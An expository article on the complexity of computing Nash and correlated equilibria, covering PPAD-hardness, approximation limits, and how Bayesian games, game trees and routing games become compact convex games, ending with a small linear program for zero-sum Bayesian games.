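# The complexity of computing equilibria in Bayesian and convex games

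## Games, equilibria and the measures of difficulty

In a game, several players each choose a strategy, and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if players may randomise. His proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists but gives no fast way to find one. The central question of equilibrium computation, a field between economics and computer science, is how long the search must take.

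The complexity of computing an equilibrium depends on the kind of equilibrium and on how the game is represented. The simplest representation is a table of payoffs, called the normal form, but many games have a far shorter description. In a Bayesian game, each player privately learns a type before acting, as when a bidder learns what a painting is worth to her. A list of types, actions, payoffs and probabilities describes the whole game. In a convex game, each player picks a point from a convex, compact set, meaning a bounded region that includes its edges and has no dents or holes, such as all the ways of splitting a budget. The player's payoff is concave in that point, so the midpoint of two choices gives at least the average of their payoffs. Many papers call these "concave games". The term "convex game" has an unrelated meaning in cooperative game theory. There, players form coalitions,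 and a game is convex if a newcomer always adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it.

### Chicken

The normal form has one cell for each combination of the players' pure strategies, and each cell holds a payoff for every player. A pure strategy is a plan that covers every situation the player might meet. In the game of Chicken, two drivers, Eli and Fyn, race towards each other, and each one's plan is a single decision about whether to swerve. Whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. The payoffs here, Eli's first, come from a lecture by Strass (2026), in *Complexity and Correlated Equilibria*.

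| Eli \ Fyn | Swerve | Race on |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Race on** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A Nash equilibrium gives each player a pure or mixed strategy such that no player can raise their expected payoff by changing strategy alone. The players randomise independently. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other races on. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 1/2. If Fyn swerves with probability q, Eli expects 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from swerving and 3q from racing on. These are equal at q = 1/2, so Eli cannot gain by changing strategy, and the same calculation applies to Fyn. In this equilibrium each driver expects a payoff of 1.5, and they crash with probability 1/4.

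### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann proposed in 1974 that players could coordinate through a shared source of randomness. A mediator draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a distribution that everybody knows, then privately recommends to each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by deviating from their recommendation, given what it tells them and assuming the others follow theirs. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees red infers that the cross traffic has green, and stops.

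In Chicken, suppose the mediator picks each of the three cells without a crash with probability 1/3. If Eli hears "race on", Fyn must have heard "swerve", so obeying pays Eli 3 and swerving would pay 2. If Eli hears "swerve", Fyn is equally likely to have heard "swerve" or "race on". Obeying then pays Eli (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 on average and racing on pays (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so Eli gains nothing by disobeying. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for Fyn. When both obey, they never crash, and each has an expected payoff of 2.

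Independent strategies cannot produce this distribution, because if each driver sometimes races on, then sometimes both do. A lottery over the three Nash equilibria cannot produce it either. In each equilibrium, "both swerve" and "both race on" have the same probability (either 0 or 1/4), and a lottery would keep them equal. Correlated equilibrium is therefore strictly more general than Nash equilibrium. It includes every Nash equilibrium as the case where the recommendations are independent and so reveal nothing about the other players.

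A coarse correlated equilibrium is weaker still. Each player must decide whether to obey the mediator before hearing the recommendation, and a player who opts out must play one fixed strategy throughout. Coarse correlated and correlated equilibria are the same when each player has two strategies, but they can differ with three. In rock, paper, scissors, suppose the mediator tells both players "rock", both "paper" or both "scissors", with probability 1/3 each. If both obey, every round is a tie. A player who commits in advance to any one strategy faces an opponent who plays all three equally often, and still breaks even on average, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent was also told "rock" and gains by switching to paper.

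### The linear program, and why Nash equilibrium has none

Write p(s) for the probability of cell s and uᵢ(s) for player i's payoff there. Let (k, s₋ᵢ) be the cell that the players reach from s when i alone switches to strategy k. The distribution p is a correlated equilibrium exactly when, for every player i and every pair of i's strategies j and k,

Σ p(s) · (uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)) ≤ 0, summing over the cells s in which i plays j,

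and when the p(s) are non-negative and add up to 1. The left-hand side is what player i gains by playing k whenever the mediator recommends j. For the coarse version, fix k and sum over all the cells instead.

For Chicken, let a be the probability that both swerve, b that only Fyn races on, c that only Eli does, and d that both do. The condition for Eli to obey "swerve" is a(3 − 2) + b(0 − 1) ≤ 0, which simplifies to a ≤ b. The other three conditions are a ≤ c, d ≤ b and d ≤ c. The distribution with a = b = c = 1/3 and d = 0 satisfies all four, with equality in a ≤ b and a ≤ c.

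The payoffs in these inequalities are known numbers, the probabilities are the unknowns, and no unknown multiplies another, so the inequalities form a linear program. Known algorithms solve any linear program in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. With n players and m strategies each, the program has mⁿ unknowns and n·m·(m − 1) incentive inequalities. The table already contains n·mⁿ payoffs, so the program is at most about m times as long as the table, and finding a correlated equilibrium takes time polynomial in the table's size. Maximising a linear objective, such as the players' total payoff, takes little extra computation. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, describe the conventional view that correlated equilibria are the more tractable kind. This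 program is much of the reason for that view, which they dispute for games whose tables would be too long to write.

A Nash equilibrium must satisfy the same inequalities as a correlated equilibrium, and p(s) must also be the product of the players' separate probabilities. This extra condition is not linear, because it multiplies unknowns together. The solutions of a linear program always form a convex set, and Strass checks directly that an average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. But averaging the two pure Nash equilibria of Chicken gives a fair coin that decides who swerves, which two drivers randomising independently cannot produce. So no linear program in these unknowns has exactly the Nash equilibria as its solutions.

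The support of a strategy is the set of pure strategies to which it gives positive probability. In a two-player game, once both players' supports are guessed correctly, the remaining equilibrium conditions are linear, but a player with m pure strategies has 2ᵐ − 1 possible supports. With three players, the conditions can be nonlinear even when the supports are known. In an example of Strass, each of three players can take a safe payoff of 1 or join a venture that pays 2 if all three join and nothing otherwise. In the equilibrium where all three randomise, the product of any two players' joining probabilities must be 1/2, so each joins with probability 1/√2. This number is irrational, so the equilibrium cannot be the only solution of a linear program with rational coefficients, because any such program that has a solution has a rational one.

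### Fast in what?

"Polynomial time" means polynomial in the length of the input, which for a game depends on how the game is written down. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, start from the fact that a game of n players with two strategies each has n·2ⁿ payoffs in its table. For 30 players that is about 32 billion numbers. If each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and those of two neighbours, eight numbers per player are enough, or 240 in all. Games of this kind, with the players placed on a graph, are called graph games or graphical games. The linear program for correlated equilibrium still has 2³⁰ unknowns, about a billion, so an algorithm that solves it in time polynomial in the length of the table takes time exponential in the length of the shorter description.

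One algorithm may fail on a game's short description where another succeeds. In graph games, the difficulty comes only from the number of players, since each player has a short list of strategies, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden published an algorithm in 2008 that overcomes it. Circuit games are harder. A circuit game specifies its payoffs with a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates that takes the players' strategies as input. If the game has two players and one's gain is the other's loss, computing its value is EXP-complete, as Schoenebeck and Vadhan recount. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. A linear program solves the same game easily if the payoffs are given in a table.

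Finding a given kind of equilibrium is at least as hard in Bayesian and convex games as in normal-form games written as payoff tables, because both classes include these games as special cases. A Bayesian game is a normal-form game when every player has only one possible type. The same is true of a convex game when each player's region is the set of probability distributions over a short list of actions and payoffs are expected payoffs.

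### Why NP-completeness does not fit

Hard problems are usually labelled NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete question would give fast algorithms for all of NP. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true.

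Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the computational problem is to find one, not to decide whether one exists. There is good reason to doubt that this problem is NP-hard. Suppose there were an efficient way to translate every formula into a two-player game and to read off, from any equilibrium of that game, either a satisfying assignment or the verdict that none exists. An unsatisfiable formula would also become a game with an equilibrium, and that equilibrium would be a short, checkable proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Few complexity theorists believe that every unsatisfiable formula has such a proof.

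A Nash equilibrium with a given special property may not exist, so NP-completeness is again the right notion for deciding whether one does. Chicken, for example, has no Nash equilibrium that gives both drivers at least 2, since its three equilibria have payoffs (1, 3), (3, 1) and (1.5, 1.5). For two-player games, Gilboa and Zemel, and later Conitzer and Sandholm, proved that deciding whether some Nash equilibrium meets given lower bounds on payoffs is NP-complete. For correlated equilibria, these bounds add only one linear inequality per player. A game may also lack a *pure* Nash equilibrium, so whether one exists is another decision problem. If the game is given as a table, one can solve this problem by checking each cell, but for graph games it is NP-complete even when the graph has degree four, as Schoenebeck and Vadhan note.

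### End-of-Line and PPAD

Complexity theorists classify problems that always have a solution by the argument that guarantees one. Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1994 for an argument about directed graphs in which each node has at most one incoming edge and at most one outgoing edge. Such a graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated nodes. Every path has two ends, so if one end is known, another must exist.

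The problem End-of-Line turns this into a search. The nodes are the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Because there are too many to list when n is large, two circuits describe the arrows. One computes a proposed successor for any node and the other a proposed predecessor, and an arrow runs from u to v when v is the successor of u and u is the predecessor of v. The all-zeros string begins a line. The task is to find the end of any line, or the start of a line other than the one beginning at all zeros. With three bits and nodes numbered 0 to 7, the arrows might run 0 → 5 → 3 → 6 and 2 → 7, leaving 1 and 4 isolated. Then 6, 7 and 2 are all correct answers. Following the arrows from 0 always leads to an answer eventually, but with 200 bits the line may have too many nodes to visit.

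PPAD consists of the search problems that reduce to End-of-Line, which means one can quickly translate any instance into such a graph and any solution back. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and every other problem in PPAD reduces to it. Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial algorithm. Such a proof would show that P differs from NP, because if P equaled NP, a fast algorithm could construct the end of the line bit by bit. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as End-of-Line, for which nobody has a polynomial algorithm.

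Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. The proof of membership in PPAD follows Nash's own proof. An equilibrium is a fixed point of a continuous function, and Sperner's lemma locates approximate fixed points at the ends of lines. To prove hardness, the surprising direction, they laid out such a line as a path through three-dimensional space and built a continuous function whose fixed points lie only at the path's unknown ends. They then built a game that computes this function. One can choose payoffs for a small group of players so that, in every equilibrium, one player's probability of choosing a certain strategy equals the sum of two other players' probabilities. With enough such groups, the game can do arithmetic. This construction gives a graphical game of degree three, which they then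 reduced to a four-player game.

Two groups independently reduced the number of players to three, and Chen and Deng reached two in 2006. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, stress that the earlier methods had not worked for two players. Two-player games might have been the easy case, since they always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities, and the old Lemke–Howson algorithm finds one exactly. The algorithm follows a line of this kind, which shows that the two-player problem is in PPAD, but in the worst case it takes exponentially many steps.

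### How accurate an answer

Because equilibria can be irrational, some error must be allowed. When all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is a profile of strategies, or a distribution for the correlated kinds, from which no player gains more than ε by deviating. In Chicken with payoffs divided by 3, "both swerve" is a 1/3-approximate Nash equilibrium, because each driver would gain exactly 1/3 by racing on. An approximate equilibrium need not lie near an exact one.

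The difficulty of the problem depends greatly on how small ε must be. With exponentially small error, ε can be as small as 2⁻ⁿ for an input of length n, and the algorithm has to produce about n correct binary digits in polynomial time. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this version hard. With inverse-polynomial error, ε is something like 1/n or 1/n³, which shrinks much more slowly as the games grow. With constant error, ε is a fixed number, such as 0.01, for games of every size. A hardness theorem is stronger if it allows a larger error, while an algorithm is stronger if it achieves a smaller one.

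Two kinds of algorithm correspond to the last two levels. A polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS, works for every ε and, once ε is fixed, runs in time polynomial in the input size n. The exponent may grow as ε shrinks, so a running time of n^(1/ε) is allowed. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS, must run in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. PPAD-hardness at inverse-polynomial error rules out an FPTAS unless all of PPAD is solvable in polynomial time. If the problem is hard at ε = 1/n³, for example, an FPTAS run at that ε would solve it in polynomial time. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* for a market that allots goods such as dormitory rooms by lottery. PPAD-hardness at some constant error rules out a PTAS as well.

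For two-player Nash equilibrium, Chen, Deng and Teng proved PPAD-hardness at inverse-polynomial error, so there is no FPTAS unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. For constant error, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta observed in 2003 that if one draws about (log n)/ε² samples from each player's equilibrium strategy, the sampled frequencies form an approximate equilibrium. An algorithm can therefore find one by trying all lists of strategies of that length. This takes about n to the power (log n)/ε² steps, which is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. If the constant-error problem were PPAD-complete, End-of-Line would also have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which most researchers doubt.

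Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that one can hardly do better if End-of-Line takes essentially exponential time, an assumption called "ETH for PPAD". Under this assumption, for some constant ε the two-player problem takes time n to the power (log n)^(1−o(1)), so there is no PTAS. The assumption is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that its models had proved the Exponential Time Hypothesis false, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. This does not automatically refute ETH for PPAD. End-of-Line can be written as a SAT formula, but the formula needs variables for every gate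 of the two circuits, and the extra length may outweigh the gain from the faster SAT algorithm. Still, the assumption behind Rubinstein's lower bound now looks less safe than it did.

When the number of players grows, computing an equilibrium to within a constant error is already PPAD-hard, and the exact error threshold is known for one central problem, that of generalized circuits. A generalized circuit is a set of variables between 0 and 1, linked by gates that add, subtract, compare or perform logic. The gates may form cycles, so a consistent assignment is a kind of fixed point. Chen, Deng and Teng invented these circuits as the middle step of their two-player proof, and many later hardness proofs start from them. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) proves that finding an assignment in which every gate is correct to within ε is PPAD-complete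 for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for ε of 1/6 or more.

A further relaxation lets a fraction δ of the gates fail. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that the problem remains PPAD-hard even then, for some constants ε and δ. This is called the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, after the PCP theorem, its counterpart for NP. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos found a polynomial-time algorithm for every δ above 1/5, so any hardness must come from smaller fractions. In a preprint released on 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of a strong form of the conjecture, in which the translation makes instances only slightly longer. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow lists the preprint in his catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), among manuscripts at different stages of verification. Several papers from that year, including those by Panageas and colleagues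 and by Anagnostides and colleagues, state some of their theorems on the condition that the conjecture is true. Both teams mention OpenAI's announcement but keep the condition, which Anagnostides and colleagues retain until human experts have verified the proof.

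## A Bayesian game written as a table and as a convex game

John Harsanyi introduced Bayesian games in 1967 to model players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. Each player i has a finite set of types Θᵢ and a finite set of actions Aᵢ. The prior p gives the probability of each combination of types, and the payoff function uᵢ gives player i's payoff for each combination of types and actions. The types are drawn from p, each player sees only their own type, and then all players choose actions at the same time.

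Every player knows the prior, so players can use their own types to learn about the types of others. With two players, a player of type t believes that the other has type s with probability p(t, s) divided by the total probability of t. For example, if two firms drill test wells in the same oil field, a firm that gets a good result will think it more likely that the other did too.

A pure strategy, or plan, assigns one action to each of the player's possible types. Expected payoffs are averages over the prior, and a Nash equilibrium for these payoffs is often called a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

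### One type against two

The lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) give a small example. Two players, here Gil and Hana, each go to the football (F) or the opera (O). Gil has one type and wants to meet Hana, preferably at the football. Hana has two equally likely types: type 1 wants to meet Gil and type 2 wants to avoid him. The payoffs, Gil's first, are:

| Gil | Hana type 1: F | Hana type 1: O | Hana type 2: F | Hana type 2: O |
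|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **O** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Gil has two plans and Hana has four: FF, FO, OF and OO, where the first letter is type 1's action and the second is type 2's. Each cell of the normal form averages the payoffs over Hana's types. If Gil plays F and Hana plays FO, half the time they meet at the football, which gives Gil 2 and Hana 1, and half the time she avoids him, which gives Gil 0 and Hana 2. The averages are 1 for Gil and 3/2 for Hana.

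| Gil \ Hana | FF | FO | OF | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F** | 2, 1/2 | 1, 3/2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **O** | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 3/2 | 1, 1 |

The cell (F, FO) is the only pure equilibrium. Gil would get 1/2 instead of 1 by moving to the opera, and Hana's payoff of 3/2 is the highest possible while Gil is at the football. In this example, the normal form is no longer than the description of the Bayesian game, since each has eight payoff pairs.

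### Ten types each

If two players have ten types and three actions each, there are 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of types. Each combination has a probability and a 3 × 3 payoff table, so the description has 100 probabilities and 900 payoff pairs. A plan specifies one of three actions for each type, so each player has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans, and the normal form has 59,049² cells, about 3.5 billion. With twenty types each, the description grows to 400 probabilities and 3,600 payoff pairs, while the normal form grows to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ cells.

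The extra length adds no information, because each cell is a weighted sum of 100 of the original 900 pairs. A player can also find a best reply without comparing all 59,049 plans. A plan's expected payoff is a sum with one term for each type, and each term depends only on the action chosen at that type, so the player can choose the best of three actions separately for each of the ten types. For the same reason, if every type has positive probability, some player can gain by changing plan if and only if some type can gain by changing its action.

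### Thirty coordinates

A player can also randomise separately at each type. Let x(t, a) be the probability that player 1 chooses action a at type t. For each type, the three probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a point in a triangle whose corners are the three actions. A complete strategy x is a point in a product of ten triangles. It has thirty coordinates, of which twenty can vary freely. The product has 3¹⁰ corners, one for each plan.

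If player 2's strategy is y, player 1's expected payoff is

Σ p(t, s) · x(t, a) · y(s, b) · u₁(t, s, a, b),

summing over both players' types t and s and their actions a and b. With y fixed, this expression is linear in x, and with x fixed it is linear in y. A linear function is concave, so this is a convex game. More specifically, it is a polytope game: linear inequalities describe the strategy sets, and each player's payoff is linear in their own choice.

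In *Bilinear Games*, Garg, Jiang and Mehta (2011) write player 1's payoff as xᵀAy, where A is a 30 × 30 matrix. Each pair of types has a 3 × 3 block in A, which is the payoff table for that pair multiplied by the pair's probability. These weights account for any correlation between the types. A second matrix holds player 2's payoffs, so 1,800 numbers and the constraints on x and y describe the whole game. Garg and colleagues note that Howson and Rosenthal had used this form implicitly in an algorithm for two-player Bayesian games.

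In the small example, let x be the probability that Gil chooses football, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that Hana's first and second types choose it. Hana's strategies (q₁, q₂) form the unit square, with her four plans at its corners. Gil's expected payoff is x(q₁ + q₂) + (1 − x)(1 − (q₁ + q₂)/2). At the pure equilibrium, where x = 1, q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 0, this payoff is 1, as in the table.

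### Why the points are enough for Nash equilibrium

A mixed strategy in the normal form is a distribution over 59,049 plans, which takes far more than thirty numbers to specify. But when the players randomise independently, their expected payoffs depend only on the thirty numbers.

To see this, let σ be any distribution over player 1's plans, and let x(t, a) be the total probability of the plans that choose a at type t. Define y from player 2's distribution τ in the same way. Player 1's expected payoff in the normal form is

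Σ σ(f) · τ(g) · p(t, s) · u₁(t, s, f(t), g(s)),

summing over all plans f and g and all types t and s. Now fix the types and group the plans by the actions they choose there. The pairs of plans with f(t) = a and g(s) = b have total probability x(t, a) · y(s, b), because the players draw their plans independently. Substituting this gives exactly the formula for the convex game. The proof works because each player has only one type in any play of the game, so no payoff depends on what a player would have done at two different types.

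Conversely, every point x comes from some distribution over plans, such as the one obtained by drawing an action for each type independently. This distribution can give positive probability to all 59,049 plans, but a player does not need to list them, because the player can wait to learn the type and then draw one action.

A player therefore gains the same amount by deviating in either version of the game. Two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the normal form exactly when the corresponding points form a Nash equilibrium of the convex game, and the same is true of ε-approximate equilibria.

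### What the points leave out

Many distributions over plans correspond to the same point. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, illustrate this with the centre of the unit square, (1/2, 1/2), which is halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1) and also halfway between (0, 1) and (1, 0). For Hana, an even lottery between FF and OO gives each type a 1/2 chance of choosing football, and so does an even lottery between FO and OF. In the ten-type game, a distribution over plans has 59,048 free coordinates, while a point has only 20.

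The difference matters once a mediator correlates the players' choices. Suppose that Gil's payoff is always 0 and that Hana, whatever her type, gets 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. A mediator recommends an action to Gil and a complete plan to Hana, in one of two ways:

- **Independent coins.** Three fair coins decide Gil's action, Hana's action at type 1 and her action at type 2.
- **Linked plans.** The mediator draws one of Hana's four plans with equal probability. Gil goes to the football if the plan is FF or OO, and to the opera if it is FO or OF.

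For either of Hana's types, both methods give probability 1/4 to each combination of Gil's action and hers. If both players obey, they meet half the time and Hana's expected payoff is 1/2. With independent coins, Hana learns nothing from her plan about where Gil is, so she cannot gain by disobeying, and the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. With linked plans, she can work out from her plan exactly where Gil is. She can go there every time and raise her payoff to 1, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. The probabilities for each type separately are enough to compute payoffs when players obey, but not to determine whether they will obey.

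The same ambiguity affects the replacement rules used to define swap regret, which measures how much a player would have gained by replacing each strategy played with another. The rule "play OO instead of FF, and leave other plans alone" turns the even lottery between FF and OO into OO for certain, but does not change the even lottery between FO and OF. Both lotteries correspond to the point (1/2, 1/2), so the rule has no single effect on that point. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues attribute the several competing definitions of swap regret in polytope games to this problem. One of these definitions uses the "vertex game", the normal form whose pure strategies are the corners of the polytopes, and so brings back the exponential number of plans.

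### Rankings and routes

The same method works for many other games with too many pure strategies to list. *From Duels to Battlefields* (2016) describes it as replacing a distribution over complete strategies with the probabilities of their parts, writing the payoff as a bilinear function of those probabilities, and finding a way to turn a solution back into a strategy of the original game.

Suppose two search engines each rank ten pages, and a user who wants a random page prefers the engine that ranks it higher. Each engine has 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings. But the outcome depends only on where each engine puts the page the user wants, so we only need the probability that each engine puts page i in position j. For each engine, these probabilities form a 10 × 10 matrix whose rows and columns each sum to 1. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every such matrix is a weighted average of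 rankings, so a hundred coordinates can replace the millions of rankings. Garg and colleagues use this game, which is due to Immorlica and others, as one of their examples.

For route choice, take a town of 10 × 10 blocks in which every street runs one way, east or south. A driver going from the north-west corner to the south-east corner has 184,756 possible routes but only 220 street segments to consider. Let f(e) be the probability that the driver uses segment e. These numbers satisfy the same conditions as one unit of water flowing through the town:

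- every f(e) is non-negative;
- the segments leaving the starting corner have total flow 1;
- at every junction between the start and the destination, the flow in equals the flow out.

The solutions form a flow polytope, whose corners are the individual routes. The driver can turn a flow into a random route by choosing among the outgoing segments at each junction with probabilities proportional to their flows. If a second driver has flow g, and each segment takes one minute for a driver alone on it and three minutes when both drivers use it, the first driver's expected time is Σ f(e) · (1 + 2g(e)), summed over the segments, which is linear in each driver's flow. The ambiguity about correlation appears here too, because two routes that cross can exchange the parts after the crossing without changing the flow on any segment.

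The method requires the payoff to be a sum over the parts of a strategy. For example, if a toll discount applied only to drivers who crossed two particular bridges, the expected cost would depend on the probability of crossing both, which can't be calculated from the separate probabilities of crossing each one.

### The sequence form of a game tree

In a game tree, a player may move several times and observe some of what happens in between. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. A pure strategy assigns an action to each of a player's information sets. In Kuhn poker, for example, each player gets one card from a three-card deck. The first player bets or checks. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player either checks, which ends the hand, or bets, and then the first player folds or calls. Each player has two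 information sets for each of the three cards, and so has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. The normal form has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells.

Randomising separately at each information set needs only a few numbers, but it does not make the payoff linear. The first player's probability of checking and then calling is the product of two separate probabilities, both of which that player chooses. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel avoided this product with the sequence form, which treats the probability of the whole sequence as one variable. For each card the first player has four variables: bet, check, check–fold and check–call. They are non-negative and satisfy

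x(bet) + x(check) = 1, and x(check–fold) + x(check–call) = x(check).

Adding the empty sequence, whose value is always 1, gives 13 variables for three cards. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts 30 final positions in the game, and the corresponding payoff matrix needs only one entry for each. In general, the sequence form grows in proportion to the game tree.

A player who has checked and now faces a bet plays such a strategy by calling with probability x(check–call)/x(check). This conversion requires perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they did or observed, so only one sequence of a player's own moves leads to each of their information sets. As *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) recounts, von Stengel showed in 1996 that, with perfect recall, the sequence form can express exactly the same behaviour as randomising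 separately at each information set. In a Bayesian game, each player moves once after learning their type, so the sequence form is the product of triangles, or of their higher-dimensional counterparts if there are more than three actions.

These descriptions can also be combined. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) studies equilibria in which players occasionally make mistakes, and make worse ones much less often. At an information set with m actions, the permitted probabilities form a polytope with m! corners. The paper uses the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem to describe this polytope with m² extra variables, which it adds to the sequence form.

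In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) use convex games as a common setting for such problems. Their examples include game trees, routing, and Blotto games, in which players divide troops among battlefields.

### Many players

Convex strategy sets remove the exponential dependence on the number of types, but not on the number of players. The standard description of an n-player Bayesian game lists n · ∏(|Θᵢ| · |Aᵢ|) payoffs and ∏|Θᵢ| type probabilities (Jiang 2011, *Representing and Reasoning with Large Games*). Ten players with ten types and three actions each have 300 strategy coordinates in total, but the description needs about 6 × 10¹⁵ payoffs. *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan 2012) starts from the same exponential growth in games where the players form a team.

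*Bayesian Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) shortens the description of a Bayesian game when payoffs depend on how many players choose certain actions, rather than on who chooses them. It represents the game as a graph in which each type has a node for each of its available actions, and players can share nodes. The payoff at a node depends only on how many players choose each neighbouring node, and a node can be its own neighbour. Extra nodes can add up these numbers over groups of actions, and a separate network describes the prior.

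In their Coffee Shop game, each player either opens a shop in one block of a grid or stays out. The payoff from opening depends on the player's type and on how many players choose the same block, the surrounding blocks and the rest of the grid. With seven players, two types and six blocks, the standard description lists 7 × 14⁷ payoffs, about 738 million. The graph needs only about a thousand, because each of the 12 combinations of type and block has at most 84 possible combinations of the three counts.

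Many equilibrium algorithms repeatedly compute expected payoffs, so a short description of a game helps only if they can compute these payoffs without expanding the description. When types are independent, Jiang and Leyton-Brown's method adds the players one at a time and tracks the probability of each combination of counts, rather than each combination of choices. For graphs whose extra nodes combine the players' choices simply, such as by adding them up, the method runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph description. When types are correlated, the running time also depends on how interconnected the network of dependencies is.

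Jiang reports experiments on Coffee Shop games with random payoffs, using ten games of each size and a limit of ten hours per run. The main tests used the global Newton method, an existing equilibrium algorithm due to Govindan and Wilson. Jiang compared the graph version with two versions that first wrote out a full table, one for the normal form and the other for a game that treats each type as a separate player. The tests varied one quantity at a time:

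| What varied | Range | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 3 to 7 | 2 types, 6 blocks |
| Blocks | 6 to 20 | 3 players, 2 types |
| Types per player | 2 to 8 | 3 players, 3 blocks |

The graph version was significantly faster, and it did not run out of memory as the games grew, whereas both table versions soon did. Another test used the simplicial subdivision algorithm on games with two types and three blocks. The version with a table for the separate types ran out of memory beyond four players, while the graph version handled up to seven.

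Much of this advantage comes from storage. With three players, eight types and three blocks, either table would have 2⁴⁸ cells, about 280 trillion, and each machine had two gigabytes of memory. The Coffee Shop game also suits the graph unusually well, because its players are interchangeable and their payoffs depend on only three counts. An action graph can represent any Bayesian game, but a game without such structure needs as many payoffs as before.

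## Zero-sum Bayesian games: solved by a small linear program

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single payoff describes each outcome. Player 1 tries to maximize it and player 2 tries to minimize it. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value v such that player 1 has a mixed strategy guaranteeing an expected payoff of at least v, and player 2 has one that keeps it to at most v. These strategies are called optimal, and a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both are optimal.

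A linear program finds the value from the game's table. Its variables are v and the probability of each of player 1's pure strategies. For each pure strategy of player 2, one inequality requires v to be at most player 1's expected payoff against it, and the program maximizes v. For the Bayesian game with ten types and three actions per player, this takes 59,050 variables and 59,049 inequalities. *The LP Formulation of Finite Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information* (Ponssard and Sorin, 1980) derives a program that needs only 40 variables and 30 inequalities for the same game.

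### One minimum for each type

As before, x(t, a) is the probability that player 1 chooses action a at type t, p is the prior and u is player 1's payoff. Suppose player 2 knows x and wants the best reply. Define

W(s, b) = Σ p(t, s) · u(t, s, a, b) · x(t, a), summing over player 1's types t and actions a.

W(s, b) is the part of player 1's expected payoff that comes from the cases where player 2 has type s, if that type always chooses b. Since player 2 can choose the best action for each type separately, player 1's payoff against player 2's best reply is the sum over s of the minimum of W(s, b) over b.

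Player 1 wants the x that makes this sum largest. A minimum is not a linear function, but a linear program can handle it with one extra variable v(s) for each type of player 2:

- maximise Σ v(s),
- subject to v(s) ≤ W(s, b) for every type s and action b of player 2,
- with x(t, a) ≥ 0, and Σ x(t, a) = 1 for every type t of player 1.

At the maximum, each v(s) equals the smallest W(s, b). Each W(s, b) is linear in x because the prior and the payoffs are known numbers.

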